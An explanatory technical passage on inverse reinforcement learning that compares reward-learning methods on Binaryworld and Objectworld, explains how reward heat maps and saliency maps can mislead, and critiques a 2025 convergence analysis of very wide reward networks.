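| 1 | 0.61 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.37 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.14 | +0.48 |

The similarities assume β = 1 and λ = 1 for every cell. As the number of differences grows, the kernel's similarity falls steadily, but the average reward keeps changing sign. The blocks most similar to an unseen four-blue block have a negative average reward, so a prediction based on them would tend to be negative. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the Gaussian process gave the correct reward for some blocks whose features it had already encountered, but inaccurate rewards for blocks whose features were new to it. It needs examples of most of the 512 patterns to do well.

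A single grid may not contain every pattern. If Binaryworld has 32 by 32 cells, each pattern appears about twice on average, and roughly one in seven doesn't appear. The demonstrator also visits only some of the cells, and may spend most of its time in the first good cell it reaches.

A network can generalise by counting blue cells. If its first layer gives all nine cells the same weight, it assigns the same reward to all 126 blocks with four blue cells, so correcting an error on one block changes the reward of the others too. It then has only ten values to learn, one for each possible number of blue cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues don't report the trained weights, so it's not certain that the network learned to count. They conclude from its scores that it learned how the features combine.

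However, a low EVD is weak evidence that a method has learned this rule. A learned reward that was correct for only half of the four-blue patterns and 0 for every other pattern would be wrong for 189 of the 512 patterns. But if we treat the cells as independent, about four-fifths of them would still be within two steps of a cell with one of the correctly rewarded four-blue patterns.

### Distractors and raw maps

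Wulfmeier and colleagues also added distracting colours to Objectworld, but left out the figures for lack of space. They write that both the network and the Gaussian process were robust to the distractors, though the network overfitted slightly more as their number grew. They attribute this to the network using some of its capacity to fit noise from the extra features. The Gaussian process guards against distractors more directly, because Levine and colleagues' training objective pushes each feature's λ towards zero. For later work, Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested dropout, which switches off random units during training, and averaging several networks.

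In another test, the five-layer network with three-by-three filters received only the raw map, which shows what is in each cell but nothing about its surroundings. With few demonstrations, it did worse than a network given the designed features, but the gap closed on both benchmarks as the number of demonstrations grew. The designed features determine the true reward, so learned features can at best match their performance here.

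The Objectworld result shows how a low EVD can hide an error. The network's input covers only a five-by-five block of cells, so it can't represent the rule exactly (see the section on training). But the block includes all but four of the 29 cells within a distance of 3, leaving out only those exactly three cells away horizontally or vertically. With 25 objects of each colour on a 32 by 32 grid, the network would miss a relevant object of colour 1 for about 5% of cells. An agent can easily do well despite such errors, so the EVD may hardly change.

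### Methods without a neural network

Choi and Kim's conjunctions did poorly on Binaryworld, but on Objectworld they recovered the rule in a form that a person can read. In Choi and Kim's version, the true reward is 1 near both colours and −2 near colour 1 alone. Their method learned four conjunctions:

| Learned conjunction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 but not colour 2 | −11.53 |
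| Near colour 1 but not colour 2, and within 9 cells of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within 9 cells of colour 3 | 0.51 |

The top two conjunctions are exactly those in the true rule. The other two involve colour 3, which is irrelevant. As a result, the penalty is 2.2 times the positive reward within 9 cells of colour 3 and 1.2 times elsewhere. It should be twice the positive reward everywhere. FIRL, an earlier method from Levine, Popović and Koltun, produced 21 features for the same task.

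Choi and Kim's method also did about as well as the Gaussian process when the demonstrations were optimal, and better when the demonstrator chose randomly 20% of the time. A neural network is therefore unnecessary when the reward has a short logical description in terms of the given features.

Binaryworld has no short description of this kind, but a modified Gaussian process can learn its reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues stacked one Gaussian process on another. The first turns a cell's features into new features, and the second predicts the reward from those. Training adjusts both layers together to make the demonstrations likely under the maximum entropy model. Two blocks with their blue cells in different places can then be close together in the new feature space, where similar features do imply similar rewards. In a plot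 of that space, blocks with the same reward form clear clusters, though blocks with different rewards were mixed together in the original features.

On Objectworld, the deep version had a lower EVD than the ordinary Gaussian process on both the training grid and new grids, and its advantage became clearer with more demonstrations. The reward rule there was slightly different, giving 1 within one step of a red object and three steps of a blue one, and −1 near blue alone. On Binaryworld, both methods performed satisfactorily on the training grid, but the deep version performed significantly better on new grids. That fits the explanation above, because new grids contain patterns the method has not seen. As in the 2015 comparison, the paper gives the EVDs only as curves.

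These results are evidence against the claim that only a neural network can learn such a reward. They also suggest that the ordinary Gaussian process failed because it compared the original features directly, and that learning intermediate features, as networks do in their hidden layers, solves the problem. Jin and colleagues did not test their method against the 2015 network, so their results don't show which is better or needs fewer demonstrations.

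### Larger networks and more data

*A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) tested whether larger networks recover rewards more accurately. The experiment used a four-dimensional grid with ten positions along each dimension, or 10,000 states. In each dimension the agent could move up, move down or stay still, which gave it 3⁴ = 81 actions. Several objects in the grid gave off positive or negative rewards that decayed exponentially with distance, and the true reward of a state was the sum of these. The features of a state were its distances to the objects.

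They generated 200,000 demonstrations of 10 steps each, from random starting positions, and measured the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. This correlation tests recovery more directly than EVD does. Since the reward depends only on the state and the agent can stay put, shaping can't explain a low correlation. The correlation rose when they increased the number of layers from three to eight, counting the input and output layers, and when they increased the number of hidden nodes from 10 to 50. Adding nodes helped more than adding layers.

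The network in this experiment did not output the reward itself. To avoid solving the task again at every update, Li and Burdick trained a network f to represent the reward plus the discounted value of the state. They then calculated the reward as

r(s) = f(s) − γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

where the maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. The value depends on everything the agent can reach, so it may be a much more complicated function than the reward. A larger network may therefore have helped by representing the value better, which would not mean that a network for the reward alone needs to be as large.

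This subtraction also magnifies errors. With γ = 0.9, f can be ten times as large as the rewards, so an error of 1% in f can equal 10% of a reward. Two such errors, one in each term of the formula, can add up to 19% of a reward.

The conditions were also favourable. The demonstrations contained two million decisions, an average of 200 per state. The true reward was non-linear in the distances but had no interactions between them, because each object contributed an amount that depended only on its own distance. The reward would have been linear if the feature for each object had been exp(−distance), scaled to the right decay rate. The experiment shows that larger networks fit this reward better when data are plentiful, but it doesn't test a rule like four-of-nine.

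With less data, a large network can overfit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) compared several methods, including linear maximum entropy IRL, the 2015 reward network and their own method, on a 5 by 5 Objectworld with two objects. They again measured correlation with the true reward. More demonstrations did not always increase the correlation. During training, the correlation peaked and then fell to a stable level, even though the likelihood of the demonstrations kept rising. Li and Burdick attribute this to a large network fitting accidental features of the sampled paths.

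They suggest stopping training early. In a benchmark, an experimenter can see when the correlation with the true reward peaks, but this is impossible when the true reward is unknown. One could instead stop when the likelihood of held-out demonstrations begins to fall, but this may not coincide with the peak in correlation.

### Conditions that made recovery easier

In all the grid experiments, the methods had the correct transition probabilities. Except in the raw-map test, they also had features that contained everything needed to calculate the reward, in a convenient form. In Binaryworld, for example, each cell's features were the colours of exactly the nine cells that determine its reward. In a real task, a designer may not know which measurements matter or how far away from the agent to look.

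The true rewards were also easy for a network to represent. Binaryworld needs only the four units in the formula from the first section. Objectworld needs just two. If p is 1 near colour 1 and q is 1 near colour 2, and both are otherwise 0, then

r = 2[p + q − 1] − [p]

gives 1 near both, −1 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere. So the experiments with designed features were mainly tests of whether training finds a suitable reward from a limited number of demonstrations. The results are encouraging on that question, but they are for small networks and simple rules.

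Training time limits how large such tests can be. In Li and Burdick's timings, one update of the 2015 reward network took 0.012 seconds with 25 states, 8 seconds with 2,025 states and 230 seconds with 7,225 states. Their method took about 2 seconds with 7,225 states, because it doesn't solve the task at each update. They caution that the methods ran on different software, which may affect the times.

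Researchers still use Objectworld, but not always to test non-linear rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a 10 by 10 version with two or three types of demonstrator, each with a different linear reward. It reports that one type was supposed to seek blue objects and avoid red ones, but in the grid the experimenters generated, its reward amounted only to avoiding red. A small random grid can therefore leave part of a reward untested.

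*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the original kind of test, with the non-linear rule, 50 objects on a 32 by 32 grid and 16 repeats per condition. It compares new distance-based reward models with two baselines, linear maximum entropy IRL and the 2015 network. It measures the true return of the soft-optimal policy for each learned reward, as well as the usual EVD. Unlike the EVD, this return depends on the scale of the learned reward. If a method learned the true reward divided by ten, the optimal policy would stay the same and the EVD would be zero, but a soft-optimal agent would act more randomly and earn less.

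## What can a plot of the recovered reward show, and what can it hide?

A reward plot colours each state by the reward a model assigns to it. On a grid, this makes a heat map, which researchers often place beside a heat map of the true reward. Comparing the two can make a badly wrong reward obvious. But two maps can look identical even when their rewards lead to opposite behaviour, and the choice of colour scale or training run can make a poor reward look good.

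### Maps in a paper and in a script

Wulfmeier and colleagues printed one sample of reward maps for each benchmark, with white for high reward and black for low. The Objectworld sample used 64 demonstrations and the Binaryworld sample used 128. They concluded from the Binaryworld maps that the network had reconstructed the reward with high accuracy. They described the Gaussian process's map as too smooth overall and blamed the method's built-in assumptions.

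Alger (2017) wrote a public implementation of the same method for a supervised university course. It includes a short script that builds a random 10 by 10 Objectworld with 15 objects, generates 20 demonstrations of 8 steps, and trains a network with two hidden layers of three units for 50 updates. The script then draws the true and recovered rewards side by side. It doesn't compute any measure of error, so the picture is the user's only evidence of how well the network recovered the reward.

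A longer script in the same package does compute the expected value difference (EVD), which Alger's documentation describes as a proxy for how good a recovered reward is. The script tests four different numbers of demonstrations, and for each one it runs the Objectworld test ten times on 16 by 16 grids and five times on 32 by 32 grids.

### What a map shows well

A plot can make some failures obvious without a statistic. In Binaryworld, the map of the true reward is speckled, but the map of the best linear approximation has broad patches because the approximation changes gradually with the number of blue cells.

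A map also shows where the errors are, whereas EVD and correlation each reduce the whole grid to one number. Wulfmeier and colleagues could see in their maps that the Gaussian process went wrong on cells with unfamiliar features. In the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, the accidental high rewards in the outer room would appear as bright spots where the agent should earn nothing. Maps also make programming mistakes easy to spot. If a script swaps rows and columns when it draws the grid, the map is recognisably a mirror image, whereas the low correlation alone wouldn't identify the mistake.

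These are all cases in which the map looks wrong. A map that looks right is much harder to interpret.

### Matching maps, opposite behaviour

Suppose an agent earns 1 for entering a goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for entering any other cell. A method learns a reward of 1 for the goal and 0.15 for every other cell. The discount factor is 0.95.

If the plotting program makes the lowest reward in each map black and the highest white, both maps show one white cell on a black background. The correlation between the two rewards is 1, because the learned reward equals 0.15 plus 0.85 times the true reward.

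Under the learned reward, an agent next to the goal can collect 1 by entering it. It can also wander forever, for a return of

0.15 + 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.95² × 0.15 + … = 0.15/0.05 = 3.

So the learned reward favours avoiding the goal from every starting cell. From d moves away, heading straight for the goal earns 3 − 2 × 0.95^(d − 1), which is always less than the 3 earned by avoiding it. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore earns a true return of 0, whereas heading straight for the goal from five moves away would earn 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

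If the error were smaller, the two maps would look nearly the same even on a common colour scale. If the learned reward for ordinary cells is c, waiting one step before entering the goal earns c + 0.95 instead of 1, so the agent prefers to wait whenever c is above 0.05. It goes to the goal if c is 0.04 and stays out forever if c is 0.06, a difference of 2% of the range from black to white.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, as explained in the section on identifiability. But here the agent chooses how long the episode lasts, so a positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode.

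Software can introduce such a constant. Before computing a policy, Alger's code subtracts the mean from the network's rewards and divides them by their standard deviation, a step labelled an "engineering hack" in a code comment. The subtraction does no harm in Objectworld, which never ends, but it can change the best policy when episodes end. Suppose a large grid has equal numbers of road cells worth −1 and mud cells worth −3, and a single goal worth 0 that ends the episode. The mean is about −2 and the standard deviation about 1, so the standardised rewards are roughly +1 for road, −1 for mud and +2 for the goal. With the original rewards, an agent hurries to the goal to avoid further negative rewards. With the standardised ones and a discount factor of 0.95, it can collect a discounted total of 20 by staying on the road. The two reward maps look identical when their colours are scaled automatically.

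Conversely, plots of the true and shaped rewards on the four-state line would look nothing alike, yet an agent behaves the same under both.

### Colour scales

Alger's script gives each of its two maps its own colour scale. The true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, while the recovered ones always have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same colour can stand for different rewards in the two maps. Readers can notice this from the colour bar beside each map, but they can't see the original scale of the network's output, because standardising the rewards removes it.

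Stretching the colours also gives every map full contrast, even the map of a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights still outputs a function of the distances to objects, so its map tends to have light and dark patches around the objects. A reader who expects such patches may mistake them for partial success. Printing the map from before training next to the final one would show how much of the pattern came from the demonstrations.

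A single extreme value has the opposite effect and makes all the other cells look alike. In the four-cell grid, A and B are halfway between black and white on the true map. If a method learns −10 for the mud instead of −1, A and B shift to 91% of the way from black to white, and the goal barely stands out from them.

Alger's longer script also draws the best action in each cell, but its colour scale makes staying put look the same as one of the four moves. The code numbers the Objectworld actions from 0 to 4, where 4 means staying put. The scale for these maps stops at 3, and the plotting program gives any higher value the same colour as 3. An agent in Objectworld earns most by finding a good cell and staying there, yet the map would show that cell in the same colour if the policy left it by action 3.

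### Which run, and which cells

Wulfmeier and colleagues don't explain how they chose the samples they printed. This omission matters less because they also report the EVD over many settings. But when a map is the main evidence, choosing which samples to print can create almost any impression. For example, if only one run in five gives a good map, an experimenter who looks at ten runs has an 89% chance of finding at least one good map to print.

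Even an honestly chosen plot is weak evidence if it comes from the only run. Alger's short script sets no random seed, so each run has new objects, new demonstrations and new starting weights. One good map is unsurprising even from a method that works half the time. If 20 out of 20 runs give good maps, a success rate below 86% becomes hard to believe, because a method with a rate of 86% would produce 20 good maps in a row only about one time in twenty.

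Most maps also don't show which cells the demonstrator visited. The 20 demonstrations in Alger's script contain 160 visits. If these were spread uniformly at random over the 100 cells, about 20 cells would have none, and a demonstrator that seeks out good cells and stays there probably leaves more unvisited. The network's rewards for unvisited cells may be correct, but they are predictions from similar cells, and the map shows them the same way as rewards for cells with dozens of visits.

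### Maps of where the demonstrator went

A map can resemble the true reward simply because demonstrators spend time where the reward is high. In the four-cell grid, an eight-step demonstration from A visits A once, B once and D six times. Plotting these counts, without any IRL, would give a plausible reward map, with the goal brightest, the mud darkest and the other two cells in between. The counts have a correlation of 0.90 with the true rewards, higher than the 0.87 for a learned reward whose only error is the size of the mud penalty.

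Counting visits is different from inferring a reward. If shorter demonstrations end as soon as the agent reaches D, the counts are 1 for A, B and D and 0 for C. Their correlation with the true rewards is still 0.82, but an agent that maximised them would have no reason to leave A.

A reward map from early in training looks much like a map of the error signal, which is the demonstrated visits minus the expected ones. If every state starts with a reward of 0 and has its own parameter, the two maps show the same pattern after one update. Further training should correct the reward map, because the model can then explain the visits to B by the reward that lies beyond it. If training stops too soon, the map still assigns too much reward to cells on the way to the real reward.

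The discount factor also needs to be high enough. One of Alger's scripts applies linear maximum entropy IRL to a 5 by 5 grid in which the demonstrator heads from one corner to the opposite one, the only cell with a reward. The script sets the discount factor to 0.01, so each extra step before a reward cuts its value to the agent by 99%. Under the true reward, such an agent would wander almost at random until it was next to the goal. To explain the demonstrator's steady progress, the learned reward has to rise along the route. The map may still look reasonable, with the goal corner brightest.

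A simple check is to plot the demonstrated visits beside the learned reward. If the two look alike, the reward map is little evidence that the method inferred anything. Another check is to plot the learned reward for a new grid, where there are no visits to copy.

### What the network responds to

A reward map shows a network's outputs but not which inputs produced them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model might learn to reward braking when the light is on. Its rewards would then be wrong if the light failed, even though they were correct on every recorded drive.

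Michaud and colleagues looked for such errors with saliency maps, which colour each part of an input by how much it affects the output. One kind uses the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the predicted reward changes. They then tested their interpretations by feeding the network altered images. They trained their networks directly on true reward values, using transitions from an expert policy. This is an easier problem than IRL, and it means the errors they found did not come from inferring rewards from behaviour.

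In Michaud and colleagues' first task, an agent moves around an 11 by 11 image to a goal block, which is in the top left or bottom right corner at random. It earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The network received the images before and after each move. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if it isn't, since the agent hides the block by covering it.

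The network's outputs on the altered images supported this guess. It gave a reward close to 1 when the goal block was deleted, though the agent had reached nothing. It gave about 0 for reaching the first block when a second was added, and a negative reward when there were many blocks and the correct reward was 1.

Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a version with goals in both corners. The network's rewards there were about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The policies still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still better than not reaching one. In a different environment, the shortcut could be disastrous. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when touched. An agent with the learned reward would head for that object and get no true reward.

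They also studied two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The most salient region in Breakout was usually the ball, as one would hope, but in Seaquest it was the score display. Seaquest's displayed score changes in the same frame as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to be useful. Removing the display left the predicted rewards unchanged in Breakout and made them much noisier in Seaquest.

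The saliency maps therefore predicted correctly which reward would change. They were a poor guide to which reward was better for training an agent:

| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
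| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Policies trained on the recovered Breakout reward, which relied on a sensible feature, earned less than two-fifths as much as policies trained on the true reward. The Seaquest reward did no worse by this measure, even without the score display. The table has no estimate of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that a reassuring saliency map means a better reward.

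Michaud and colleagues point out that saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important, even though some changes affect decisions more than others. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes no decision, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change many. They warn that saliency methods may miss a problem and could create a false sense of security.

### Pairs of paths

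*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward with pairs of short paths instead of pictures of single states. Both paths start from the same state, but one is part of what the agent did and the other is an alternative. The user sees the average reward that the model gives each path. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the model penalises swerving.

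Most pairs are uninformative, so a program searches for informative ones by scoring pairs on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similar paths, and a starting point where the choice of action matters. Wehner and colleagues applied this method to a reward learned by adversarial IRL from 1,000 demonstrations. The task was set in a grid representing a burning building, where an agent rescues people and reduces the fire.

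The evaluation used a neural network in place of human users. The network learned from 800 pairs and predicted the average reward of paths it had not been trained on. Pairs from the most thorough search improved its predictions more than pairs from a simpler search, and both were much better than random pairs. However, the correlation between its predictions and the model's rewards was never above 0.60, which leaves at least 64% of the variance unexplained. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few examples, or that the 46 handmade features given to the network left out something important. The reward was also noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike. They tested only one learned reward in one environment, so it isn't clear how well the approach works elsewhere.

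Averaging can also hide an error in the reward. Wehner and colleagues use averages so that the length of a path doesn't affect its score, but in the 0.15 example length matters. A five-step path that ends at the goal has an average learned reward of (4 × 0.15 + 1)/5 = 0.32, and five steps of wandering have an average of 0.15. A user who saw this pair would wrongly conclude that the reward favours the goal. The correlation in their evaluation doesn't detect the error either. They chose it because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can when the agent is able to end the episode.

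### Making plots stronger evidence

Most real tasks have no true reward to compare with, so EVD, EPIC and STARC cannot be used. Michaud and colleagues give this as a reason to inspect the learned reward itself. They also argue that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy it produces, just as it is easier to know that a driver is heading for the airport than to predict each turn. They use saliency maps to form hypotheses and altered inputs to test them. Reward plots can be used in the same way. If a plot suggests that the network rewards cells near both colours, the experimenter can build a grid to test this.

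When a true reward is available, maps of the learned and true rewards should share a colour scale with zero marked on it, because the sign of a reward matters when the agent can end the episode. A map of the learned reward minus the true one is even more informative. In the 0.15 example, this difference is 0.15 everywhere except at the goal, so the error is easy to see. The experimenter must subtract the raw values, because stretching or shifting the learned reward to fit the true one first would make the difference zero in every cell of this example.

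A scatter plot puts the true reward of each state on one axis and the learned reward on the other. If the learned reward is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. In the 0.15 example the points lie on a straight line that starts too high, so the correlation can be 1 even though the reward is wrong. A scatter plot also works when the states don't form a grid. For example, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn rewards for route choice on a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's.

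Binaryworld allows a more direct plot because it has only 512 possible blocks. An experimenter can run all of them through the network and plot the learned reward against the number of blue cells. If the network has learned the rule, the points at four blue cells lie close together, and so do those at five. If it has only memorised some of the blocks, the points at four and five spread widely. The plot would distinguish the two cases even when their EVDs are equally low.

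An experimenter can deal with chance and selection by printing the maps from every run, or one map of the average reward and another of how much it varies across runs. Hatching the cells that no demonstration visited would show which colours are extrapolations. None of this helps if the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. The documentation for econirl, a software package with a causal version of the method, distinguishes reward maps that users can interpret from maps that only fit behaviour. Its conditions for interpretation include known transition probabilities.

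If the reward depends on the action or the next state, shaping can make a correct reward unrecognisable. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Jenner and Gleave to simplify a learned reward, before anyone looks at it, by transforming it into an equivalent one. The four-state line shows that the simplest version depends on what "simple" means. These three rewards differ only by shaping:

| Move | Reward for arriving | Cost per step | Cost of mistakes |
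|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.171 |
| 1, stay | 0 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |
| 2, stay | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second version uses a potential of 1 in every state except the last, and the third uses the value of each state under the optimal policy. The first has the fewest non-zero entries, but minimising the sum of the absolute rewards would select the third, whose total is 0.63, over the second (0.7) and the first (1). All three are easier to read than the shaped reward that runs from −9.5 to 9.5. The first shows where the goal is, and the third shows which moves are wrong and how much each one lowers the return.

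## Is a large enough network guaranteed to find the right reward?

A large enough network can represent almost any reward, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right one. Training also has to find suitable weights, and there have to be enough demonstrations to distinguish a good reward from one that fits them by chance. A 2025 analysis of very wide reward networks claims to cover all of these requirements, but its main result is about how well the reward predicts the demonstrator's behaviour, which is a weaker property than being close to the true reward.

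### What universal approximation leaves out

The universal approximation theorem, which dates from around 1990, states that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, there is a network with a single hidden layer that stays within that tolerance everywhere on the region. This matters for IRL because small errors in a reward reduce an agent's return only slightly. If a network's reward is within η of the true one in every state, an agent that optimises it loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) in discounted return, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

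The theorem doesn't give the width the network needs. With yes-or-no features, one can always build a network with a separate unit for each pattern that outputs 1 for that pattern and 0 for the rest. The four-of-nine rule takes 252 units this way, although four units are enough. A rule about the 25 cells of a five-by-five block could take 33 million.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights or specify how many demonstrations are needed. That number can differ greatly between networks that represent the same reward, since the 252-unit network, unlike the four-unit one, has to learn each pattern separately.

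### Maximum likelihood with two update speeds

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, studied whether training reaches the best weights. Their objective is a discounted log-likelihood,

L(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

where the average is over demonstrated paths and π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the network's reward. Choosing θ to maximise L is called maximum-likelihood IRL. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the objective.

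Zhang and colleagues train a second network to approximate the soft Q-values instead of solving the task exactly for each new θ. In each round, the Q network takes one step towards satisfying the soft Bellman equations. The reward network then takes one step based on a comparison between a demonstrated path and a path from the current policy. Over K rounds, the Q network's step size is K^(−3/4) and the reward network's is proportional to K^(−σ), for some σ between 0 and 1. The Q network is meant to adapt faster than the reward changes, so that the policy stays close to the soft-optimal one.

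The theorem bounds the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient of L. After K rounds, both bounds are on the order of K^(−1/8), plus an error that depends on the network's width. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds, or 100 million for ε = 0.1, and halving ε multiplies the count by 256. Another version of the algorithm takes more Q steps in each successive round instead of just one. It needs about ε⁻⁴ rounds, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1, which add up to 50 million Q steps. So the bounds, constants aside, don't show that the single-step version saves computation.

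The ε⁻⁸ count needs a better proof, because the printed one has an error at the point where the two speeds should matter. It cites the triangle inequality to bound the fall in the Q network's squared distance from its target by the squared length of the step. But a step of length 1 that reduces the distance from 10 to 9 reduces the squared distance by 19, although the step's squared length is only 1. Because of this error, the bound on the policy is the same however fast the reward changes. The paper even suggests a σ of size 1/8, which would make the reward steps much larger than the Q steps.

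### Why a very wide network is almost linear in its weights

The reward network in the analysis has one hidden layer of m units:

r(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ[θⱼ · x]

Here x is the feature vector, scaled to length 1. Each bⱼ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, so training changes only the θⱼ. For a given input, a unit that is on contributes bⱼθⱼ · x, which is linear in its weights, and a unit that is off contributes nothing. The reward is therefore linear in the weights until some unit switches on or off.

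In a wide network, few units need to switch on or off. Researchers usually divide the sum of the m units' outputs by √m, not m. Changing one input's reward by 1 then requires moving the weights a total distance of about 1.4. If 10,000 units share that movement evenly, each moves by 0.014 from a starting length of about 1. With ten features, only about 3.5% of the units are close enough to their threshold to switch, compared with about 34% in a network of 100 units.

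Training would be much easier if the rewards were linear in the network's weights. L is the smallest value, over all policies, of the demonstrated return minus the sum of the policy's own return and entropy bonus. For each fixed policy, this quantity is linear in the rewards. If the rewards are also linear in the weights, L is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave, so it has no local peaks below the global maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that L is concave up to an error of order m^(−1/2), where m is the network's width, so quadrupling the width halves the error. They conclude that in the limit of infinite width, any point where the gradient of L is zero is a global maximum.

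Dividing by m instead of √m weakens this result. The reward then changes by at most 1/√m times the distance the weights move, so the weights must move at least √m to change a reward by 1. That is about 1 per unit, as much as the unit's starting length, so many units will switch on or off. The m^(−1/2) in the proof comes from this small slope, not from units staying on or off. The error the proof allows also grows with the distance moved, so it is no longer small when the weights move √m. However, one definition in an appendix to the paper does use √m.

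Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a finite set of demonstrations, the formula for L as a minimum is exact when moves always succeed. When moves can fail, some demonstrators will have been luckier than average, and the likelihood and the minimum treat this luck differently. The likelihood is then not concave in general, even for a linear reward. The minimum is still concave, but it may use the data less efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't know whether any algorithm is both as accurate as possible and fast enough to run, even for small tasks.

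### What the almost-linear network can learn

The units in the formula have no constants, which the universal approximation theorem requires. Suppose blue is +1/3 and red is −1/3 in Binaryworld. Swapping all the colours turns x into −x and flips the sign of the four-of-nine reward. For any number z, [z] − [−z] = z, so

r(x) − r(−x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼθⱼ · x,

which is a weighted sum of the colours. A network of this kind can therefore explain no more than 5.5% of the variance in the reward at any width, the same as a linear reward. Adding a constant feature to the input solves the problem.

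Even then, a network that stays almost linear keeps the features it started with. Correcting the reward of one block changes the reward of another in proportion to the number of units that are on for both, multiplied by x · y. The table compares this influence with the similarity that the Gaussian process used, both scaled to 1 for identical blocks. The constant feature has the same size as the others.

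| Cells that differ | Gaussian process | Very wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The almost-linear network is nearly the same as a Gaussian process, and on Binaryworld the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations than the 2015 network. The 2015 network probably did well because training changed its features, which the almost-linear analysis rules out.

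### The other assumptions

Zhang and colleagues also assume the following:

- Under any policy, the agent can get from every state to every other and soon forgets where it started. In the four-cell grid, a policy of always staying put violates this.
- States are continuous and the number of actions is finite.
- Inputs rarely fall close to any given plane through the origin, so few of them are near a unit's threshold. A finite grid with more features than actions violates this.
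- For a fixed reward, the soft Bellman equations have one solution among the linearised Q networks.
- The Q network's weights stay within a distance B of where they started, and B is large enough to include a good solution.

The error from finite width includes a term of order B^(5/4)m^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many units. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a very wide network as a limitation and leave finite widths to future work.

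### Does it recover the true reward?

A corollary adds the effect of having limited data. Let θ\* be the weights of the true reward and θ̃ the weights that maximise the likelihood of N demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) ≤ ε if N ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε²m²(1 − γ)²).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward. But L depends on the reward only through the policy, so rewards that produce the same policy have the same L. On the four-state line, the shaped reward has a gap of exactly 0, although it gives −9.5 for a move whose true reward is 0.

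The best θ need not be unique, although the paper argues otherwise, citing the approximate concavity of L and the assumption about the Q network. A concave function can have a flat top. In the example with three end states, the likelihood is concave in the rewards, but adding 100 to all of them doesn't change it. The assumption about Q gives each reward at most one solution, but two rewards can still have the same policy. Different weights can also give the same rewards, since exchanging the θⱼ of two units with the same bⱼ doesn't change any reward.

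The corollary also assumes that the true reward of "an action" is known. If this means one action in every state, the assumption would rule out shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that fixing the reward of one action in each state, or a weighted average over actions, leaves only one reward that fits a soft-optimal policy. On the four-state line, knowing that staying put always has reward 0 excludes the shaped reward, which gives −0.5 for staying in state 1. But the corollary's proof sketch never uses this assumption and still bounds only the likelihood.

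The sample bound is also implausible. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a network of width 100 needs

2 × ln 40 / (0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01) ≈ 7.4

demonstrations. At width 1,000 the answer is 0.07, less than one demonstration.

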